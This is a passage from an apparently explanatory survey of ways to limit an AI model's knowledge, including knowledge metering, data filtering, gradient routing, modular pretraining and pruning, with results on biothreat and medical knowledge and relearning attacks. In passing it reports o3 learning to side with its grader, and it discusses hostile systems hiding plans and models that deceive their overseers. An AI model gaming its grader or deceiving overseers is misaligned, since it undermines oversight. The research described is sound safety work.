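The rule keeps whatever helps with the task, so developers could choose a task on which facts don't help. Drexler (2015) chose the task of learning in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). (MDL stands for minimum description length, and "distillation" here means compression, whereas today it usually means training one model to imitate another.) The report assumes a hard case in which AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, nobody can read what they contain, companies will use them anyway, and nobody knows how to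 control a superintelligent agent.

Drexler suggested that developers ask such a system to rewrite an AI to be as small as possible, rather than as smart as possible, provided that the result could still pass a broad range of tests after studying for them. Storing anything the course of study will supply would then waste bits. The smaller AI would lose vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach. It couldn't recover that vocabulary by pure reasoning, which gives no hint of whether to reconstruct English, Chinese or Klingon. It would also lose history, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical quantities such as the electron's mass. Drexler expected it to retain, at least implicitly, the kind of knowledge found in mathematics, logic, statistics and computer science.

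Compression should also remove plans, because a specific plan for acting in the outside world has to contain facts about that world that a learner doesn't need. Drexler considered the objection that a hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery the learner does need. He answered that the compressing AI could build new, compact machinery that does the same job, so nobody would have to understand the old machinery to discard it. This relies on the compressing AI doing what the developers asked. If they doubted that, Drexler would have them return to an earlier, harmless version and compress at several points along the way.

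The developers now have a learner with almost no facts, and they use audited material to teach copies of it different subjects. One might learn structural mechanics and another aerodynamics. Drexler calls this control of inputs *knowledge metering*. Developers can then compress each specialist again on its own tasks, which removes knowledge it doesn't use and can even remove its ability to learn. A specialist that kept learning could pick up a good deal about clients from a long series of bridge briefs, so it can start every task from the same saved state, or *checkpoint*, and retain nothing from the previous one.

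Narrow specialists solve only parts of problems, so Drexler would connect several of them. The report's main example is an engineering system. A "chat-and-sketch-bot" discusses requirements with the user, and another specialist turns the result into a formal, essentially physical specification. Other specialists generate designs and test them in simulation. A curator stores good designs in a catalogue, so the system accumulates engineering knowledge but not knowledge of its users. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about a tool that picks its explanations for their effect on the reader, because the component that can talk to people has no part in choosing the design, which is left to components without access to the conversation.

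Drexler acknowledged that metering controls what a system receives but not what it can infer. The limits of inference are clear for some subjects, such as vocabulary, but he wrote that the extent of what a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". Bostrom's peptide chemist illustrates the same difficulty. Drexler also warned that safe components can add up to a dangerous system, and that there is no sharp line between the reasoning used in circuit design and in strategic planning. A system could follow his template and still carry unacceptable risks. When FHI announced the report, it called the range of safe applications an open question.

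The scheme also faces a practical obstacle, because it needs a learner that can become an expert from a curriculum small enough to audit. A neural network with random weights can learn but contains no facts, and Drexler noted in 2015 that deep learning separated learning ability from knowledge in this way. But today's language models become capable only after training on trillions of words, and they acquire their general ability and general knowledge from the same text. A learner that needed far less data would make the scheme much more practical.

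Drexler later seems to have put less weight on ignorance. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* reports his view that broad knowledge of the world is compatible with a strong and safe focus on one task. Its example is a machine translation system, which can have broad knowledge and still do nothing but translate.

### How much a weight can hold

A cruder way to limit stored information is to build a smaller network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a network of a given size can hold by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of fact the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights holds 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the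 knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised until they reached this capacity, then memorised less about individual examples as they relied more on general patterns.

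At these capacities, limiting a model's size won't by itself exclude much dangerous information. At 2 bits per weight, even a model with a million weights, tiny by current standards, could hold 2,000 recipes of 1,000 bits each. A model too small to store any dangerous fact would probably also be too small to read a bridge brief.

### Moving facts out of the weights

Developers can also keep facts in a separate store. Under the keep-or-drop rule, this might work because holding a fact in the weights no longer lowers the loss if the model can look the fact up. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds database look-ups to the training text where facts appear. It leaves the retrieved values out of the loss, so the model is trained to make the right query but not to remember the answer. Models with fewer than 400 million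 weights performed competitively with considerably larger ones on standard tests. A developer can remove a fact by deleting its entry in the database.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari and colleagues at Apple (2025) store common knowledge in a small base model and rarer facts in a large bank of additional weights. For each input, the system fetches only the part of the bank that seems relevant. A base model of 160 million weights, with 18 million more fetched from a bank of 4.6 billion, performed about as well as an ordinary model with more than twice as many weights. They designed the system to run capable models on small devices, but it would also let a developer ship the bridge model without the parts of the bank on toxicology.

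Both designs make the restriction easier to inspect and adjust than a penalty does. They work best for separate facts, such as a date of birth or a boiling point. Skills can't easily go into a database, and Apple's design separates common knowledge from rare knowledge, so a general understanding of people would tend to stay in the base model. Anyone who can connect the model to a fuller store can give it back the missing facts.

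### A cap on total predictive ability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on what models learn that doesn't concern their weights or the subject matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of text. Pachocki wants companies to compare their models by *perplexity*, which expresses the average prediction loss as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 1 bit is a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin flip. In Hinton and van Camp's message, perplexity measures the length of the corrections but not the length of the weights.

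Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

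Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want limits that loosen as safety methods improve, and want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

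Models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Davidmanheim (2026) objected almost at once, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models both need 6 bits to predict a word, one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 3 bits per token, and one that splits it into three has a loss of 2. The second model has a lower loss even though it predicts the word no better. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this distortion.

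Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but warns of its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A cap on loss alone would therefore miss whatever a model learns at that stage, which is also when o3 learned to side with its grader.

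Like a plain penalty on size, a limit on perplexity does not separate on-task from off-task knowledge. Two models can have the same loss when one predicts engineering reports unusually well and the other predicts people unusually well. The limit would still allow narrow models. A model trained only on engineering would predict general text badly, so it could become excellent at bridge engineering without coming near the limit. But a model that knew virology and little else would pass just as easily, so Pachocki's proposal to combine perplexity with other measurements is important.

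## Filtering training data and masking gradients

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for better predicting any text, including poison recipes, and a penalty has to outweigh that reward. Developers can instead remove the reward by preventing the model from learning from off-task text.

This is the limiting case of a penalty. Suppose developers sort the training text into on-task and off-task parts, and add a penalty that grows as the model gets better at predicting the off-task part. The simplest choice for the penalised quantity Q is minus the off-task loss, which gives

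total loss = on-task loss + off-task loss − λ × off-task loss

= on-task loss + (1 − λ) × off-task loss

When λ is 0, this is ordinary training. At 0.5, off-task text counts half as much as the rest. At 1, it drops out of the formula, so the model learns exactly what it would have if the developers had deleted that text. Above 1, training rewards bad predictions on that text, which a network can produce without losing any knowledge, so 1 is the natural upper limit.

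In the keep-or-drop rule, g is the amount by which a piece of knowledge lowers the loss. Filtering sets g to zero for knowledge that helps only with off-task text. If the knowledge also helps with text the developers kept, learning it still lowers the loss. For example, if developers delete every manual on persuasion, the model can still learn about persuasion from novels and court transcripts.

Filtering training data and masking gradients can both be done without measuring bits inside the network. Both require someone to label the text, though, and the restriction can only be as good as the labels.

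### Dropping documents

The simplest form of filtering deletes whole documents before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many more scientific papers.

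To find the unwanted documents, the researchers started from 24,453 papers that others had assembled as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from these papers. The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the later mixture. A weaker filter treated the web documents the same way but used a small classifier to review the suspicious documents in the later mixture, where it deleted only 4.96% of all documents.

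The keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. It included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in many harmless articles. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little. The more compute-intensive version of the filter, in which the classifier reviewed suspicious documents from both stages, added less than 1% to the training computation.

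They measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about the same kind of biology. It turned out to be easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. So they used two stricter versions. One leaves out the 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. The other hides the options and checks which of the four answers the model finds most probable. Guessing would score 25% on either. The results, in per cent, were:

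| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They beat guessing when the options were shown, probably in part because a model can rule out an implausible answer without having learned the right one. Filtering barely changed the general scores, although these models were not strong to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

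For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the models on the stand-in papers for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best safeguards developers add after pretraining. One such safeguard is *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its representations of a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned no biothreat biology from the same text.

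The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power won't stop anyone who has the weights. A lack of good data might, because the WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. However, an attacker who already has a few of the right documents can also paste them into the prompt, and the filtered models could use facts supplied that way.

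Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false biology to the later mixture. One set contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was wildly wrong. Neither clearly improved on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models guess better on multiple-choice tests.

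Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove their source, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier distinction between facts and tendencies, and it implies that the good results for biology are weak evidence about flattery or lying.

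### Masking the loss on single tokens

Filtering training data by whole documents is imprecise. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from sentences occasionally quoted in its English training documents. To prevent this by removing documents, the developers would have had to discard all the English text around each quotation.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Suppose medicine is the forget domain and the training data contains the sentence "The surveyor caught malaria while measuring the riverbed". In *loss masking*, the model still reads the whole sentence, but its prediction of "malaria" doesn't count towards the loss, so training never pushes the weights to make that word more likely. The other words count as usual.

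This still leaves the model some reason to learn what malaria does. If the next sentence reports that the surveyor missed a week of work, a model that knows malaria causes fever will predict it slightly better, and the words about missing work still contribute to the loss because they aren't medical.

### Replacing tokens

*Token removal* closes most of this gap. The software replaces "malaria" with a placeholder that shows only that a word is hidden, and masks the loss there too. The model never reads the word, so it can't learn what tends to follow it, but it has to train on text with missing words.

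Both methods need a label for every token, and labelling billions of tokens by hand is impractical. Rathi and Radford began with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a language model's representations into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in a phrase. They found 600 features related to medicine. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. The second condition covers phrases like "insert the catheter", in which only one word is medical on its own.

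Running this tool over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security depends on the words before and after it.

They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. They used medicine as the forget domain, rather than a dangerous subject, because models of this size are too weak to show any dangerous ability. The retain domain was everything else, including biology, which was the hard case because it is closely related to medicine.

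One study compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents in models with 521 million weights, removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering.

The effect grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured it by estimating how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the filtered model's training compute with token removal, and about one thirtieth with document filtering. These ratios describe the loss on medical articles, not how much work an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

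The larger models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. They showed no noticeable loss on the humanities or on sciences other than biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the ordinary model, and one wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

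The relearning test compared each method with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model until its representations of a subject turn into noise. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring medical knowledge to the ordinary level took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The document filtering result is much weaker than the one for biothreats. Medicine may be harder to remove by filtering documents because health advice, unlike laboratory techniques for viruses, is scattered all over the web.

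### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether ignorance of medicine makes a model harder to control, since such a model may not recognise a medical question. They trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the ordinary model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the ordinary model. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

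Their explanation is that refusing a whole missing subject is easy, because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. To check, they trained simple classifiers on the models' representations. With the filtered models, the classifiers separated medical words from other words almost as well as with the ordinary model, but they were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed two subjects would therefore struggle to teach the model to treat them differently.

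### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford also flipped some of their labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors did less and less damage. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing a token. The filter then deletes nearly all the medical text and a good deal of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn what it needs from the rest. But performance on other subjects also fell as the filter grew more aggressive.

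A harder problem with labels is that the classifier marks text that is *about* medicine, while the developers want to remove text that *makes the model better* at medicine. A chapter on statistics might improve the model's medical ability without being about medicine. Models larger than those in the experiment might also learn a subject from the few passages the classifier misses. Rathi and Radford say that the trend could reverse at larger sizes for this reason, so the slowdown they measured shouldn't be extrapolated to today's leading models without further experiments.

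### Routing gradients into weights that developers delete

Another response to bad labels is to let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in a part of the network that the developers will later remove. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. Training normally computes a gradient for every weight and updates every weight. Gradient routing multiplies some of these gradients by zero, depending on what the text is about. The network's prediction stays the same, but only the chosen weights learn from the text.

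In one experiment, researchers added spare units to a small model and trained it on children's stories. In stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, they directed the learning from selected words towards the spare units. They then deleted those units and repaired the model with a little fine-tuning on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed the model's knowledge of forests better than filtering did.

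The reason seems to be an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. They showed it most clearly in a model with 303 million weights, where they routed the learning for a single word, "California", into one number of the model's representations. After training, that number was also tied to Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other places they had not routed. Once part of a network begins to specialise in a subject, it apparently also learns related material that isn't labelled.

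Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, *selective gradient masking*. In each layer they reserve a small part of the network for the forget domain, and call the rest the retain weights. The rule for updating them depends on the label:

| Label on the text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | All | Reserved weights only |
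| Retain domain | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |
| Uncertain or missing | All | All |

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The first rule stops labelled data on a topic such as biology from updating the weights that will remain. The second trains the remaining weights to work without the reserved ones, so the deletion does less damage. The third is ordinary training, and it relies on absorption for the reserved weights to store most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology data.

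Shilov and colleagues measured how well this works by training models on the same children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked through, whereas filtering would have let through all of it. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny and the two languages share few words.

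### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Their more realistic experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. In each layer, they reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each word. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles. For comparison, a weak filter deleted only the biology articles, while a strict filter also deleted those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

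At any given level of general knowledge, gradient masking left less knowledge of biology in the model than either filter did. An article on chemistry can contain a lot of biology. The weak filter leaves all of it in the training text, while the strict filter removes it along with the chemistry. Masking did better because the reserved weights could take up some of the biology while the chemistry stayed.

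Shilov and colleagues report that masking slowed training on general knowledge by 6% (their appendix also gives 5%). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model trained with masking did only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute. The equivalent figure was 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict filter. Both filters beat ordinary training on general knowledge, because the compute they saved on biology went into more text about history and culture.

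The relearning test measured how many biology tokens it took to bring the loss on biology back to an ordinary model's level:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. So the masked and filtered models needed roughly two thirds as much biology as the ordinary model had trained on, as one would expect if they had to learn most of it from the beginning. After RMU, a tenth of the ordinary model's amount was enough, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

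Masking's small lead over the weak filter is less certain. The masked model was slightly worse at everything, which could also have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early, so that it was only as good as the masked model at other subjects, the two relearned at about the same rate. The comparison with RMU is much less likely to depend on this difference in ability. All of these figures measure the loss on text, though, and tests on a model this small can't show whether the method would stop a capable one from helping with a real weapon.

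### Removable modules

A company may want to offer a model with virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each kind of customer. Gradient routing can in principle produce both models from one run, since the developers can keep a copy from before the deletion. In the Wikipedia experiment, however, that copy did only as well at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, because few weights had been free to learn the subject. Shilov and colleagues got much better results from looser masks.

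In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) design the whole network for this use. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject.

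The core and the virology module predict virology text together. The module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only half the time. The method stops short of the limiting case and deliberately lets some virology reach the core, because cutting it off completely would make the finished model worse at virology even with the module on. During a fifth of the general training, a randomly chosen module is also active, which gets the core used to working with or without a module.

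Roland and colleagues compared their single model with five models trained on separately filtered data, one with general knowledge only and four with one added subject each. The single model performed close to all five and took a fifth of the compute to train. It could also run with several modules on at once without losing ability, so four modules give 16 possible combinations.

Labels made the largest difference. When half of the training text was unlabelled, removing a module left the model about as good at the removed subject as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the compute. With filtering, the figure was 85%, because the filter has to let unlabelled text through. These percentages seem high because much of the loss on a virology paper comes from predicting plain English, which every version of the model has learned.

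In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and both became more effective as the models grew. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and the largest modular one behaved oddly on the subject it was meant to keep. Their relearning test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject. They don't know how well the separation would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a product. This is a large gap, given how much o3 learned about its graders through reinforcement learning.

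The core learns everything that nobody assigned to a module, so leaving every module off unless a customer needs it only approximates least privilege. If the developers didn't think to give persuasion its own module, for example, the core will learn it and every customer will get it.

### What an allow-list would need

All of these experiments used block-lists, in which the researchers named a subject and used classifiers to detect text about it. With an allow-list, the classifier instead detects text about bridge engineering and discards whatever it doesn't recognise. Nearly all text is then unwanted, so even a small error rate lets a lot of it through.

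To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of a trillion tokens are relevant to the task, and a classifier keeps 90% of the relevant text and 2% of the rest.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant text | 50 billion tokens | 45 billion |
| Off-task text | 950 billion tokens | 19 billion |
| Off-task share | 95% | about 30% |

Nearly a third of the remaining tokens are off-task, even though the classifier makes few mistakes. To reduce that share to 1%, the classifier would have to let through no more than about one in 2,000 off-task tokens.

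The 30% figure makes the filter look somewhat worse than it is. The filter still removed 98% of the off-task text, the same share of unwanted documents that the biothreat keyword list caught, and it did so without anyone naming the subjects to remove. The remaining risk depends on which off-task text the filter misses. If the misses were spread evenly, each dangerous subject would shrink to a fiftieth of its former size. They would more likely cluster near the edge of the permitted domain, for example in reports where engineers describe how they won over a planning committee. For a developer worried about persuasion, the filter would be weakest on text about both persuasion and bridges.

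Repetition could make the leaks worse. Only 64 billion tokens are left, so to train for the original trillion, a developer would have to go through them, including the leaked passages, about 16 times. Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies that models store more of the information that is repeated more often in training. The developer could instead train a smaller model. By the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, which Shilov and colleagues also used, 64 billion tokens suit a model of about 3 billion weights, while a trillion would suit one of 50 billion.

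Gradient routing might handle the leaks better. Developers could mark the clearest engineering texts as the retain domain, route clearly unrelated text to the reserved weights, and leave doubtful cases unlabelled. Absorption would then have to work for thousands of unrelated subjects at once, and the reserved weights would have to hold most of what people write about. The largest test by Roland and colleagues used only 20 modules, each for one topic in a set of children's stories, and the separation held up reasonably well.

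In 2020, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher then at MIRI, proposed an allow-list called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The main purpose was to keep it from learning to model people, since a system that can't predict its overseers would have difficulty deceiving them. Hubinger thought this narrowness might make the model safer, because developers wouldn't have to trust its behaviour far outside what they had trained it on, but could also seriously limit what it could do.

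STEM AI would guard against a different danger from the one in the biothreat experiment. Virology and nuclear physics are sciences, so an allow-list for science would admit much of what O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed. A developer worried about both dangers would need a block-list for hazardous science as well. Scientific writing also reveals much about people, because scientists use their papers to flatter reviewers, play down weak results and thank funders. This same problem made Christiano doubt that anyone could hide information about humans from a model. Formal proofs and simulation data would reveal much less, but a model trained only on those couldn't read instructions written in English.

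A developer who filters the training text with an allow-list also has to pretrain a new model for every task. This is a strong reason to narrow an existing general model by pruning or distillation instead.

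## Narrowing a general model after training

A company that already has a general model could train it further only on permitted material, such as bridge briefs and good designs, and try to make it lose the rest of what it has learned. Methods for this differ mainly in how much of the old network they keep.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Like a bottleneck, fine-tuning on bridge briefs doesn't push a model to erase its poison recipes. It may still do them some damage as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for many purposes.

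Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* by comparing almost 30 models with the versions they came from, on 12 public tests. They counted a question as forgotten if the model got it right before the extra training and wrong afterwards, then subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. If accuracy on a four-option test fell from 80% to 70%, for example, about 7% of the original answers would be lucky guesses. A repeated guess has a good chance of being wrong, so guessing alone would make about 2% of the questions look forgotten.

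The cases closest to the proposal were Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, general models that their developers had trained further on large amounts of code or mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting, spread across subjects, with more in the mathematics models and less in larger models. Some of this apparent forgetting was only a change in how the models formatted their answers. For example, a coding model asked about a US president might put the name inside code, which made the answer hard to extract.

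*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much larger losses, with fine-tuning on narrow tasks lowering general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Training one model only on permitted material, in this case nutrition, made it worse at identifying off-topic requests. It acknowledged 10.7% of the queries that weren't about food, down from 99.6% before the training.

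But a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion weights on 12 narrow datasets. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After Qwen2.5-7B had trained on SNIPS-7, a set of requests to a voice assistant, its score on a mathematics test fell from 39.3% to zero. When the researchers attached a small side network, with about 0.13% as many weights as the model, the score rose to 35.8%. Another network had generated the side network's weights from a record of how fine-tuning had shifted the model's representations, and the side network itself was not trained on this model.

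The side network is probably too small to have supplied that much mathematical ability itself, so most of that ability must have survived in the model. Programming recovered less well. On one test, fine-tuning cut the score from 56.1% to 1.8%, and the repair raised it to 36.0%. With LoRA, deleting the added weights is a simpler way to restore everything.

To explain such results, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a loss of access, which affects all the old facts together, from a slower erosion of each fact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in networks trained on an artificial grammar and then on text without some of its rules. The longer this second training lasted, the more steps a network needed to relearn the missing rules. Relearning began to take longer while a simple classifier could still read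 the rules from the network's representations almost perfectly, so slow relearning can come from suppression as well as erasure. After the longest training, the representations of the rules were gone, so fine-tuning can erase knowledge if it lasts long enough.

Most researchers in this area want to prevent forgetting, but their advice can be reversed to encourage it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), which mostly tested models of up to 46 million weights, attributes forgetting to a model drifting away from the text it was pretrained on. Mixing in text the model generates greatly reduces forgetting, provided the network has enough capacity for both the old material and the new. Developers who want a model to forget should therefore leave such text out, and they could also reduce the model's capacity.

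### Pruning with a sparsity penalty

*Pruning* takes capacity away by deleting parts of a network. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied whether it can turn a broad network into a narrow one, using only data from the wanted task. They divide the weights into groups, for example all the weights that lead into or out of one unit, and give each group g an *ablation score*:

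s_g = | average of [L(θ) − L(θ without g)] |

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the loss on an example of the wanted task, and the average runs over many such examples. If deleting a unit raises the average loss on Python code from 1.20 to 1.21, the unit scores 0.01. The developer deletes the lowest-scoring groups first. This is an allow-list method because the developer specifies the wanted task and doesn't have to list what the network should lose.

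Testing every unit of a large model separately would take too long. For language models, Michaud and colleagues therefore estimate all the scores from a single gradient. They multiply each weight by its gradient, add up the results within each group and take the absolute value of the sum. These estimates correlate moderately with the true scores.

Pruning works cleanly only if different skills occupy different units, and ordinary training gives a network no reason to arrange them that way. Michaud and colleagues therefore also tried training the network further on the wanted task with a *group lasso* penalty:

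R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

total loss = loss on the wanted task + λ × R(θ)

For each group, the group lasso squares the weights, adds them up and takes the square root, so a unit with weights of 3 and 4 contributes 5. The square root helps shrink whole groups to zero, because lowering a group's contribution by 0.01 always reduces the penalty by 0.01 × λ, however small the group already is. With a penalty on plain squares, shrinking the group from 5.00 to 4.99 would reduce the penalty by about 0.1 × λ, but shrinking it from 0.05 to 0.04 would reduce it by only 0.0009 × λ. That penalty would make unneeded units small and then almost stop shrinking them, whereas the group lasso keeps shrinking units until they reach zero, unless they help with the wanted task.

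### A skill that did not come back

Michaud and colleagues first tested the penalty on an artificial task. Each input had 18 task bits and six control bits, with each control bit assigned its own three task bits. If one control bit was on, the network had to determine whether the three corresponding task bits contained an odd number of ones. If three were on, it had to do the same for all nine corresponding task bits together. They trained networks on two separate nine-bit skills and the simpler skills that made them up, then tried to keep one nine-bit skill and remove the other.

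Without the penalty, pruning quickly damaged the wanted skill. A thousand more training steps could often repair it, but they could often partly restore the unwanted skill too. The two skills shared units, and how much they shared depended heavily on the random seed.

Michaud and colleagues trained a network on the wanted skill for 10,000 steps with the penalty (λ = 0.001) and then pruned it. The penalty let them delete more units without losing the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

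This is the clearest evidence that a penalty applied after training can remove a skill nobody has described to the training software. The task is a good test of whether any of the skill remains in the network, because a network can't learn a nine-bit skill from scratch in a thousand steps, so any quick recovery must rely on parts that survived. But because the task is so hard to learn, it gives little idea of how hard relearning would be in practice. Most dangerous knowledge is probably much easier to learn, so a model that had lost it completely might still relearn it from a modest amount of text.

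### Even digits and Python

The two more realistic experiments in the paper measured how efficiently a developer can produce a small network that does the required task. One started from a network with two layers of 1,200 units that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy.

Michaud and colleagues compared group-lasso pruning, pruning by estimated scores, training a small network from scratch, and distillation in the modern sense, where a small network learns to imitate the large one. At a given network size, both kinds of pruning reached the target with less data than the other two methods. Only pruning consistently met the target with fewer than 25 units. However, the group lasso was very sensitive to its settings, and the best approach was often to delete units quickly, let accuracy collapse and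 then retrain without the penalty.

The other experiment narrowed Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to predicting Python code. Training with the group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly less accurate. It was more efficient to skip the penalty, prune the model immediately, and then train it on more Python to repair the damage. This also took less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama model.

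After a moderate amount of repair, deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. If Llama's Python skills had been in separate units from everything else, the scores should have helped a great deal. The skills seem instead to be spread across much of the network, or at least arranged in a way that these scores don't detect. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated way of choosing units might do better.

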